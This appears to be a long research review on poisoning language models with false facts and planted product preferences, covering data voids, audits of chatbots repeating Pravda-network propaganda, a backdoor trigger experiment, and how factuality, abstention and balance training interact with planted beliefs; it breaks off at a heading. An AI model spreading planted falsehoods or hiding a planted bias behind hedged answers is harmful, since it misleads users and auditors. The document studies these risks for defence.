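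In a simulation, the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. These figures put the share of correct alarms at about 80%, slightly below the 81.3% that *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives. For every 100 harmful passages, the program would miss 8 and raise about 22 false alarms. In everyday use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

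The screen checks the model's output against recorded relations after training, so the number of false articles in the training data doesn't matter. However, the relevant relation must have been recorded correctly. Medicine has such records for many drugs and diseases, but a company screening recommendations of the best printer would have no agreed relation to store.

### The dose that overturns a fact

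Churina and colleagues' 50% is a share of the text about a particular fact, while Alber and colleagues' 0.001% is a share of all the training text, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks.

Text that contradicts a falsehood protects the true fact well against outright reversal. In experiments by Krestnikov and by Churina and colleagues, a consistent falsehood had to make up about half of the recent text on a question before models favored it as much as the truth. When a tenth of the text was false, models usually still favored the true answer.

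The protection is weaker against occasional errors. If 1% of the relevant text is false, the count model gives the false answer about 1% of the time, no matter how many true texts there are. If an assistant samples its answers and has millions of users, even an error that rare would reach many people.

The number of attempts needed for a full reversal depends on how many texts address the exact claim. Suppose 200,000 texts contradict a falsehood and an attacker wants to match them with comments. If roughly one attempt in 750 succeeds, the attacker needs about 150 million attempts. If only 200 of those texts address the claim and the rest just mention the subject, 150,000 attempts would be enough. A specific claim about a famous subject can therefore be much less protected than the subject's fame suggests.

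## Obscure facts and data voids

Most checkable facts are far more obscure than the capital of France. Examples include the year a village school opened, the name of a flight instructor, and which army holds a particular hamlet this week. Such questions have correct answers, but sometimes no reliable page gives them.

### Searches with few good results

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search-engine queries that return little or nothing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to any search term for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page held mostly text that weather, directory and land-price sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone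 who built a website about the town and did a little search optimisation could have reached the first page too. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led to a second page of results, so an attacker needs little more than a place on the first.

Some voids last only a few hours. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Before reporters had confirmed much, people on Twitter and Reddit linked the town and the gunman's name to the left-wing movement Antifa, and their claims reached the first page of search results.

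A void can also exist within a widely covered subject such as crime. Almost nobody outside white supremacist circles made web pages containing the phrase "black on white crime", so a search for those words led mainly to racist sites. For a search engine, a void depends on the wording of the query as well as its subject.

### Learned in training or found by search

Golebiewski and boyd were writing about search engines. A chatbot can pick up text from a data void by two routes, and only the first is training-data poisoning.

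The first route is training, where a false page has no effect until the developer releases a model trained on it. The page also competes with all the other training text that answers the same question. Deleting it from the web afterwards does not remove what the model learned.

The second route is live search, in which the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, adds some of the returned pages to its prompt, and writes an answer based on them. The model's parameters don't change. A false page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, and stops affecting them when the page disappears or the developer blocks it. The page competes only with the few others that the search returns, so even 100,000 correct pages may not help at all if they use different words from the query.

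Scarcity helps the attacker on both routes, but evidence about one says little about how much text the other would take.

### A pilot who did not exist

After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media circulated a story that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) traced what happened next. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers.

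The pilot's name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America, so a search for the pilot would find little except the invented story. The Danish Defence Command told NewsGuard by email that several of its employees had that name but none was an F-16 instructor. A chatbot can't use such a denial until someone publishes it. Meta's and You.com's chatbots both repeated the pilot's death as fact.

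When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered heavily in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces. Both questions are factual, but they differ in how much reliable coverage was available. NewsGuard picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often chatbots fail on obscure claims.

Sadeghi describes the chatbots as "infected" by the story, a term that could refer to either route. A model whose training ended before 17 January could have found the pilot only by searching.

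In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) deliberately created similar conditions. They made 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers, or 42.3% excluding pages on new websites that search engines had to discover unaided. Only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning.

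The questions always included the attacker's terms. A parent might type the name of an unknown supplement after a stranger recommended it in a forum, but would be unlikely to reach the attacker's page by asking about supplements in general. The 31% also includes answers that linked to the page without endorsing it. Guerra and colleagues excluded poisoned training data from their study, so their result applies only to live search.

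### Thirty-three per cent or five

The best-known dispute about data voids concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that the articles were really meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

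NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots that April for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found far fewer false answers.

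| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Wording | Neutral, leading or malicious | Neutral, with a yes or no required |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a falsehood | Asserting it, or repeating it with only a caveat | Confirming it |
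| Answers repeating a falsehood | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The wording probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although Donald Trump's social media app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, which makes it easy to answer "no". NewsGuard's malicious prompts sometimes included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The 33% combines all three prompt styles, so it doesn't show how often someone asking a neutral question would get a false answer.

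Scoring seems to explain less. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links, four used the links to support a false claim. Another 20 said that the claim was unverified or that reports conflicted. If NewsGuard's analysts had counted all 20 as misinformation, the rate would have risen from 5% to about 10%. This calculation misses any other answers that repeated a claim with a caveat but without a Pravda link.

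The two groups' disputed rates of false answers differ more than sixfold, but their figures for how often the chatbots linked to Pravda are much closer. NewsGuard's figure is 12%, or 16% excluding the two chatbots that never cite sources. The 16% is twice the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for choosing obscure claims and prompts designed to evade safety filters. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users ask leading questions and that propagandists try to make chatbots produce falsehoods. It also expects later replications to differ, because chatbots start citing fact-checks once they appear. This explanation is reasonable for new claims, whose data voids fill up as the one around Sutherland Springs did, but less so for the older claims in the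 March audit, which drew on stories the network had spread since April 2022.

### Where the Pravda links appeared

Alyukov and colleagues based their case for data voids on which questions produced the links:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with Pravda links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
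| Details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The pattern fits the idea that chatbots use poor sources when good ones are missing, but it rests on fewer observations than the total of 416 answers suggests. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* shows that all 34 links came from five pairings of a chatbot with a question. Microsoft's Copilot linked to Pravda in every answer to three questions and in half its answers to a fourth. Grok-2 did so in six of its eight answers to a fifth. ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Two of the five questions about details found only in Pravda stories produced no links from any chatbot, so obscurity alone was not enough to produce one.

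The links also don't explain most of the 21 false answers. Gemini gave 14 of them and never linked to Pravda. It may have relied on other websites or on something it learned in training, or guessed "yes". Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were inventing answers, because several made the same mistakes and none made up web addresses, but they say they can't rule it out. In a small comparison of model versions, they also found that Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers in the United Kingdom, while Grok-2 had supported none.

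### What the audits can show about training

NewsGuard describes grooming as saturating training data, but its clearest examples come from live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its audit about two weeks later, too soon for any developer to have collected the article, pretrained a model on it and released the model.

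Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda would have appeared across all types of question. The links did not appear that widely, which is good evidence that the network had not taken over the search results for famous subjects. It is weak evidence about training, because a model can repeat something it learned in training without linking to any page. Under the count model, poisoned training data would also mostly change answers about obscure claims, so we would expect falsehoods to be concentrated on obscure questions whether they came from search or from training.

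Filling a data void may be the easiest way to groom a model, so an attacker doesn't have to choose between the two. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at voids would be more selective. This is evidence about the network's intentions, but publishing large numbers of articles indiscriminately can still fill a void by accident. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, also argues that the two audits are compatible, and that propaganda does well on obscure subjects until someone rebuts it systematically.

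Evidence of intent has since become stronger, at least for a different Russian operation. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) noted a lack of evidence that any disinformation campaign was specifically meant to groom models. A year later, Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with networks of reference sites, including about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The company's staff set up at least three imitations of Wikipedia before a hosting provider blocked them. The documents don't show whether any model's answers changed.

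### State sources on well-covered subjects

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers subjects that are far from obscure. It examines 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics from the war in Ukraine, including peace talks, refugees and war crimes. About 18% of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, and only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network.

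The chatbots cited Russian state sources more often when the wording was slanted, in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a fixed view, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. Guerra and colleagues, by contrast, found no large effect when they made their questions more sceptical or more excited. The results may differ because a request for one-sided material changes which pages the search returns, whereas in a true void the chatbot finds the same few pages whatever the user's tone.

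Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids could explain why some topics produced more state sources than others. Almost a quarter of the answers about Ukrainian military recruitment cited state sources, while answers about refugees cited them least often. But the audit did not measure how much reliable text existed on each topic, so it can't test that explanation. Counting citations is also a looser measure than counting false answers, since an accurate account of peace talks might well quote the Russian foreign ministry.

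The language of the question made little difference. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and in Italian, and in 9 of 60 in German and in French, all languages with a great deal of text online. Sadeghi reports that the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group found in tests that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, where there is less other text online to compete with Pravda articles.

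### Audits from 2026

The later audits give very different failure rates, depending on which claims the testers chose. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, of six chatbots with web access on 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The test used neutral and leading questions but no malicious ones, so easier prompts may partly explain the improvement on NewsGuard's 2025 figures.

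*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested only claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated these claims in about 70% of their answers, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, or roughly 34% of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or roughly 20% of all its answers.

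One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported its capture in July 2026, but according to GDI it had not happened. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting that ministry.

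GDI then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. In 34 matched answers, the number with results from those sites fell from 30 to 1, but Claude agreed with the claim about as often as before (10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to show that blocking had no effect. Sadeghi describes a similar pattern in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. Golebiewski and boyd argued in 2018 that removing bad pages from a void leaves room for new ones unless someone also publishes good ones.

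*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a third test, in which researchers at the think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a fake Russian human rights group, including a claim that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, treated them favourably in 16.6%, and discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source in another 30.9%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested a model, since retired, that was available only to developers and not through ChatGPT.

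Testing a model with search turned off shows more clearly what it learned in training. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models this way, using 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* reports that Claude models scored highest and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. The scores reflect everything the developers did, including post-training, so a poor score is not evidence that anyone poisoned the model.

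NPR also describes work relevant to both routes by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If a few accurate articles can fill a data void in training, a few inaccurate ones might too, although this is an inference.

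Pravda's pages also have a plausible path into training sets through Wikipedia, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia articles that cite the network's pages as sources.

### Counting independent sources

Alyukov and colleagues asked only factual questions, yet the number of answers with Pravda links ranged from none to all eight, depending on the question and the chatbot. Whether a question is factual is therefore a poor predictor of how exposed it is. The amount of independent text that answers it may be a better predictor, for preferences as well as facts. None of these audits included preference questions, so nobody has yet compared the two predictors directly.

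The number of pages alone would be misleading, because many may be copies. NewsGuard traced only 207 distinct false claims to the Pravda network despite its millions of articles, and every report Claude found of the capture of Volnoye led back to one ministry. A researcher could count the separate sources behind the answers to a set of factual and preference questions, add the same amount of poisoned data for each, and test whether the count or the type of question better predicts which answers change. If the count does, the answer about Volnoye should be about as easy to change as a preference between two little-known makers of garden hoses, and a preference between Coca-Cola and Pepsi should be closer in difficulty to the capital of France.

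## What post-training does to facts and to preferences

Even if an attacker could plant a false claim that Volnoye was captured as easily as a preference for one garden hose maker over another, the developer would have different options for correcting them. The developer can find out who holds the village, mark the model's answer wrong and use that mark in later training, but can't mark the hose recommendation wrong in the same way because "better" might mean cheaper or longer-lasting.

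### What a reward can change

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. For the usual form of this objective, a standard result gives the log-odds that the model would reach if training ran all the way to the optimum:

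new log-odds of A against B = old log-odds + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. If A is true and B is a planted falsehood, the rule can give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, which raises the log-odds of the truth by 1/β. If A is HP and B is Epson, the developer has no record to justify different rewards. With equal rewards the last term is zero, so the log-odds stay where the attacker left them. The developer can still reward another kind of answer, such as a balanced comparison, a recommendation that states its criteria, or a refusal to choose.

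The invented figures below show the effect of a reward that multiplies an answer's odds against any unrewarded answer by 100:

| Question | Answer | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Planted falsehood | 90% | 0 | 8.3% |
| Fact | "I don't know" | 9% | 1 | 82.6% |
| Fact | Truth | 1% | 1 | 9.2% |
| Preference | HP | 72% | 0 | 6.6% |
| Preference | Epson | 18% | 0 | 1.7% |
| Preference | Balanced comparison | 10% | 1 | 91.7% |

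The falsehood started out 90 times as probable as the truth and ended up slightly less probable than the truth. Most answers are now "I don't know", because that answer earns the same reward as the truth and started out more probable than the truth. On the preference question, the balanced comparison becomes the most common answer, but HP is still four times as probable as Epson.

In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and the model learns only from answers it writes. If a planted falsehood has a probability of 99.9% and the model writes eight answers at a time, all eight will be false more than 99% of the time. They then get the same reward, so training has no better answer to reinforce. This method may therefore be least effective against the most firmly planted falsehoods.

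### Checking answers against documents

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied such a reward to two finished assistants, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 select real user requests whose existing answers contained verifiable facts. For each request, they collected up to ten web pages related to the existing answer, dropping requests with fewer than three. During training, another model compared each new answer with passages from these pages. The answer got a reward of 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

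In the larger model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short questions it answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The model became more selective. For example, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The selection steps leave out the attacker's answers about both Volnoye and garden hoses. A request for the best hose may contain little to verify, and an obscure fact may have fewer than three pages about it. If an attacker publishes enough pages about that fact, the request could pass the three-page test, and the checker would compare the model's answer with the attacker's text. Factuality training of this kind should work best on well-documented facts, which are also the hardest to overturn by poisoning.

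Product recommendations that did get into the training set would receive unreliable rewards. An answer recommending HP would pass if the search found only reviews that favoured HP, but if the search found a review that favoured Epson, the checker might treat the difference of opinion as a contradiction.

Other methods score each claim separately. VeriScore, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as a standard comparison, splits an answer into claims and checks each against retrieved evidence. Rewards based on VeriScore also include terms for detail and relevance, because a model could otherwise score well with a very short answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that checking one answer this way can take several minutes, and that models can raise their scores with true statements that don't address the question. When Chen and colleagues trained on a VeriScore reward,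 the larger model's score on a test of general answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 after training on their all-or-nothing reward.

Checking claims also does little about selective praise. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that these methods score the claims in a model's answer and ignore what a full answer should contain. A poisoned model could recommend HP with a list of true statements about its printers, leave out everything good about Epson, and still get a perfect accuracy score.

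*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model, without using web search, for staying consistent with verified knowledge that the base model already expresses. This uses fewer resources, but if poisoning has stopped the base model from stating a fact, the reward does little to restore it.

General quality ratings are a poor substitute for any of these checks. Chen and colleagues also trained the larger model on another model's overall ratings of its answers, and the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

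### Learning to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train models to abstain from questions they are likely to get wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two such methods. In R-Tuning, a model answers a set of questions and a judge grades its answers. The model then trains on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" where its own answer was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for abstaining.

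*TIAR* (2026) works out when abstaining pays under TruthRL. If the model's answers to a question are right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The expected reward for answering is negative when p, the model's chance of being right, is below 0.5, so the model does better to abstain on those questions. If abstaining earns a reward of a, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2. A reward of −0.5 for abstaining lowers it to 25%, and a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead varies the penalty for wrong answers, up to 20 times the reward for a right one. At that maximum, answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above about 95%.

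*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and avoiding false answers. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which a model learns during training to abstain from every question. All its answers then get the same reward, so the model can't learn to start answering again.

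The effect of post-training on a planted falsehood depends largely on whether the training set includes the question. If it does, R-Tuning trains the model on the correct answer, and TruthRL penalises the false one. If it doesn't, the model has to rely on a general habit of abstaining when it is uncertain, and poisoning may remove that uncertainty. A model trained on thousands of consistent pages giving a false date may show fewer signs of doubt about it than about a true date that appeared twice. Abstention training could then make the model cautious about the true date while it still asserts the false one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but most of the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted held up when a user challenged them, which suggests that the models weren't very uncertain.

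### Truth training on a poisoned model

No known study has poisoned a model during pretraining and then trained it for factuality or abstention. The false facts that survived in Zhang and colleagues' experiments therefore show only that general training for helpfulness and safety doesn't reliably remove such facts.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that targeted training might be better at removing the effects of poisoning. They planted a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Their post-training included safe replies to harmful requests, and afterwards the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The planted beliefs, which the training did not address, persisted. The comparison is loose, because the trigger still often made the models produce broken text, and they may never have learned the harmful behaviour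 properly. Zhang and colleagues also note that an earlier study found safety training ineffective against backdoors planted during fine-tuning.

The closest available test is by Tian and Rizoiu, who trained models on false capitals and then tried to repair them with further training on text, without a reward. Text that left out the affected countries didn't help. In one set of Qwen models, the false city appeared in answers to 121 of 165 test prompts before this further training and 146 after it.

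True statements about the same countries worked much better on direct questions. In one version of the experiment, where false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models ranked the true capital higher in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But in the eight-card guessing game, the player found the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 88.4% for clean models given the same correction. The player chose the planted city in only 25 of the 825 choices. The models' yes-or-no answers had become close to random, so the player usually picked an unrelated city.

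Another version of the experiment added the false statements alongside the true ones, which is closer to what an outside attacker can do. After correction, the true capital ranked first in 98.8% of comparisons, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The poisoned models sometimes did better than the clean ones and sometimes worse, so there was no clear lasting damage. These experiments used a single model with three runs per condition. In Llama and Gemma models, the same correction harmed clean models too.

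The correction also depended on knowing which statements were false. Developers who don't know what an attacker has planted could correct it only if a much broader set of questions happened to cover it.

A narrow check can also miss the main falsehood. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

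Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this training commercial models receive. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that the developers of leading reasoning models use reinforcement learning but don't document their reward functions.

### Training for political balance

Developers have published more about how they handle contested political judgements. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion without taking sides. Anthropic also puts similar instructions in the system prompt for conversations on its own website. Under its principles, Claude should be factually accurate on every subject and give several perspectives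 where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

Anthropic measures the result by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A second model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

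OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from five political angles. A grader model scores each answer on five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as its own and covering only one side. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the company's earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) links the work to a July 2025 US executive order that aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government.

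OpenAI's test put GPT-5 ahead of OpenAI's older models, while Anthropic's put it behind four competitors' models. The two companies compared different models, in different configurations, on different measures, so the results don't conflict, but they show how hard it is to reward balance. Two tests that ask for a country's capital would normally share an answer key. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score on its test.

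Neither company reports testing this training on a model with a planted political view. Such training could make a poisoned model less likely to volunteer the view, and OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage might detect a slant. But both tests concentrate on American politics, so they provide little evidence about answers on, say, the Chinese government.

Post-training that doesn't aim for balance may strengthen a model's political leaning. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's positions kept the same direction throughout post-training. Politically engaged documents were rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining data (about 2.5% versus 5.4%), but they were more one-sided. There were about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the example answers and 4.5 in the preference data, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining sets. The evidence is correlational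 and comes from one family of models.

### Nothing equivalent for products

Neither company's political documents cover commercial recommendations. Anthropic's traits and paired requests are all about political and social subjects, and OpenAI's questions are about policy and culture. The trade publication MediaPost drew the same distinction in its coverage of OpenAI's results, asking how the company could prevent brand bias that comes from training data and reviews.

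The companies may still have rules or private tests for recommendations. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, covers far more than politics, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for how well models follow it. But the published work on political balance gives no reason to assume that anyone has trained a model to be neutral between HP and Epson. Parikh found that post-training can shift brand recommendations by accident.

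A tester could easily adapt Anthropic's method by asking for the case for HP and the case for Epson, then comparing the quality of the two answers. However, a poisoned model might give equally good answers and still recommend HP when a user asked which to buy.

Neutrality is also a less suitable goal for products than for politics. A shopper usually wants a recommendation, and one printer may suit them better than another. A developer who trained the model never to choose would remove the attacker's influence from its open answers, but would also make those answers much less useful to shoppers.

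### When the user wants one name

Hedging can hide a planted preference without weakening it. In the invented example above, the trained model gives a balanced comparison 91.7% of the time. An auditor who collects 20 open answers would expect about one that names only HP and probably none that names only Epson, which is too few to reveal a bias. If a user then asks for one name, and this only rules out the balanced answer, the model names HP 80% of the time, as it would have before training.

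Chen and colleagues' experiment shows something similar for facts, although the models weren't poisoned. They tested the larger model on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, once allowing it to say "I don't know" and once telling it to make its best guess.

| PopQA result | Before factuality training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when it could abstain | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct answers when it had to guess | 20.2% | 20.6% |

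Training removed most of the model's wrong answers when it could abstain, but when it had to guess, it was still wrong almost four times in five. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model kept its knowledge and became better at recognising its limits. It also means training changed when the model answered but hardly changed how many answers it got right. If a planted falsehood behaved like these ordinary errors, a user could bring it back by insisting on an answer. The main difference from a planted preference is that the developer could still teach the model the correct fact.

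Forced-choice and open-ended tests can therefore both mislead, and their results can contradict each other, as they did for Mistral's political answers. OpenAI chose open questions for its own test because multiple choice covers only a small part of how people use ChatGPT. But an open answer can look neutral without answering the question. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated two answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A model rewarded with such ratings could learn to evade questions.

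In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, some written answers stated the false capital although the model ranked the true one higher, but none stated the true capital when the model ranked the false one higher. A good result on the ranking test was therefore weaker evidence about the written answer than a bad one. The 2- or 3-point effect on brands that remained in Graf and colleagues' larger models might never appear in a hedged answer, but it could matter more in software that requires the model to choose one supplier from a list.

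Training a model to state its criteria might limit the damage better than training it to hedge. If an assistant recommends HP because of its lower ink cost per page, a checker can compare that claim with test results, and factuality training can penalise the claim if it is false. The user can also see that the recommendation depends on ink cost. An attacker could still influence which criteria the model mentions and how it weighs them, and no record would show that ink cost should matter less than print quality.

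## Checking a suspicious answer by reasoning, challenge and audit

Once a poisoned model is in use, someone has to notice that an answer is wrong. If a model claims that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, a user can ask for the two heights separately. If it gives about 4,800 metres for Mont Blanc and 8,800 for Everest, it has contradicted itself. If it gets the heights wrong too, the user can look them up in an atlas. But if a model recommends HP over Epson, the user has no such numbers to ask for, and the recommendation may fit everything else the model says about printers.

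Even a falsehood that conflicts with other knowledge can survive questioning, as most of those that Slocum and colleagues planted did.

### Arguing a model out of its answer

In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how easily one language model can persuade another to change its answer. Their objective questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, then had another model argue for a specific wrong option. For subjective questions, they used 1,000 debatable claims that a model could support, oppose or stay neutral on.

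Persuasion succeeded more often on the subjective claims than on the objective questions. For example, Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 on 10.9% of the subjective claims and 8.2% of the objective questions when it argued directly. When the argument passed through two other models first, the rate rose to 31.7% on the subjective claims but stayed at 8.2% on the objective questions.

However, the subjective test was easier for the persuader. If a model supported or opposed a claim, the persuader only had to move it to "neutral", because the researchers deliberately left out full reversals. On MMLU, the persuader had to get the model to swap a correct answer for a specific wrong one. Each claim also had three answer options and each MMLU question had four, so a model that answered at random after hearing the argument would count as persuaded 33% of the time on the claims and 25% on MMLU.

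Reasoning before answering made the models harder to mislead. On the objective questions, it cut wrongful persuasion by 3.4 to 10.4 percentage points, though an earlier version of the paper gives the reductions as 7.8% and 29.7%. On the subjective claims, the benefit depended on which model was arguing. In a supplementary test using a five-point agreement scale, Qwen2.5-7B moved the model Hunyuan 53% of the way to the target when Hunyuan reasoned first and 87% when it didn't. DeepSeek-R1 moved it 79% of the way in both cases.

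All of this persuasion came through the prompt. The models' parameters still held the correct answers to the MMLU questions, so the models could draw on what they had learned when they reasoned. In a poisoned model, the parameters favour the false answer, and the same resistance to argument could keep the model from correcting it.

Challenging a model is also a poor way to test whether an answer was planted, because a model can abandon a true answer for bad reasons. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, arguments from Hunyuan persuaded Qwen2.5-7B to give a wrong MMLU answer 46.3% of the time. Attaching Hunyuan's reasoning to the argument raised this to 65.8%. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length still gave 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion instead gave 70.9%. A user who argues at length might therefore change an answer whether or not it was poisoned.

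Showing a model two answers side by side, without saying which one the user prefers, may reduce this problem. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares this format with a conversation in which the user objects, and hypothesizes that models give in more easily in the conversation.

### When facts give way more easily

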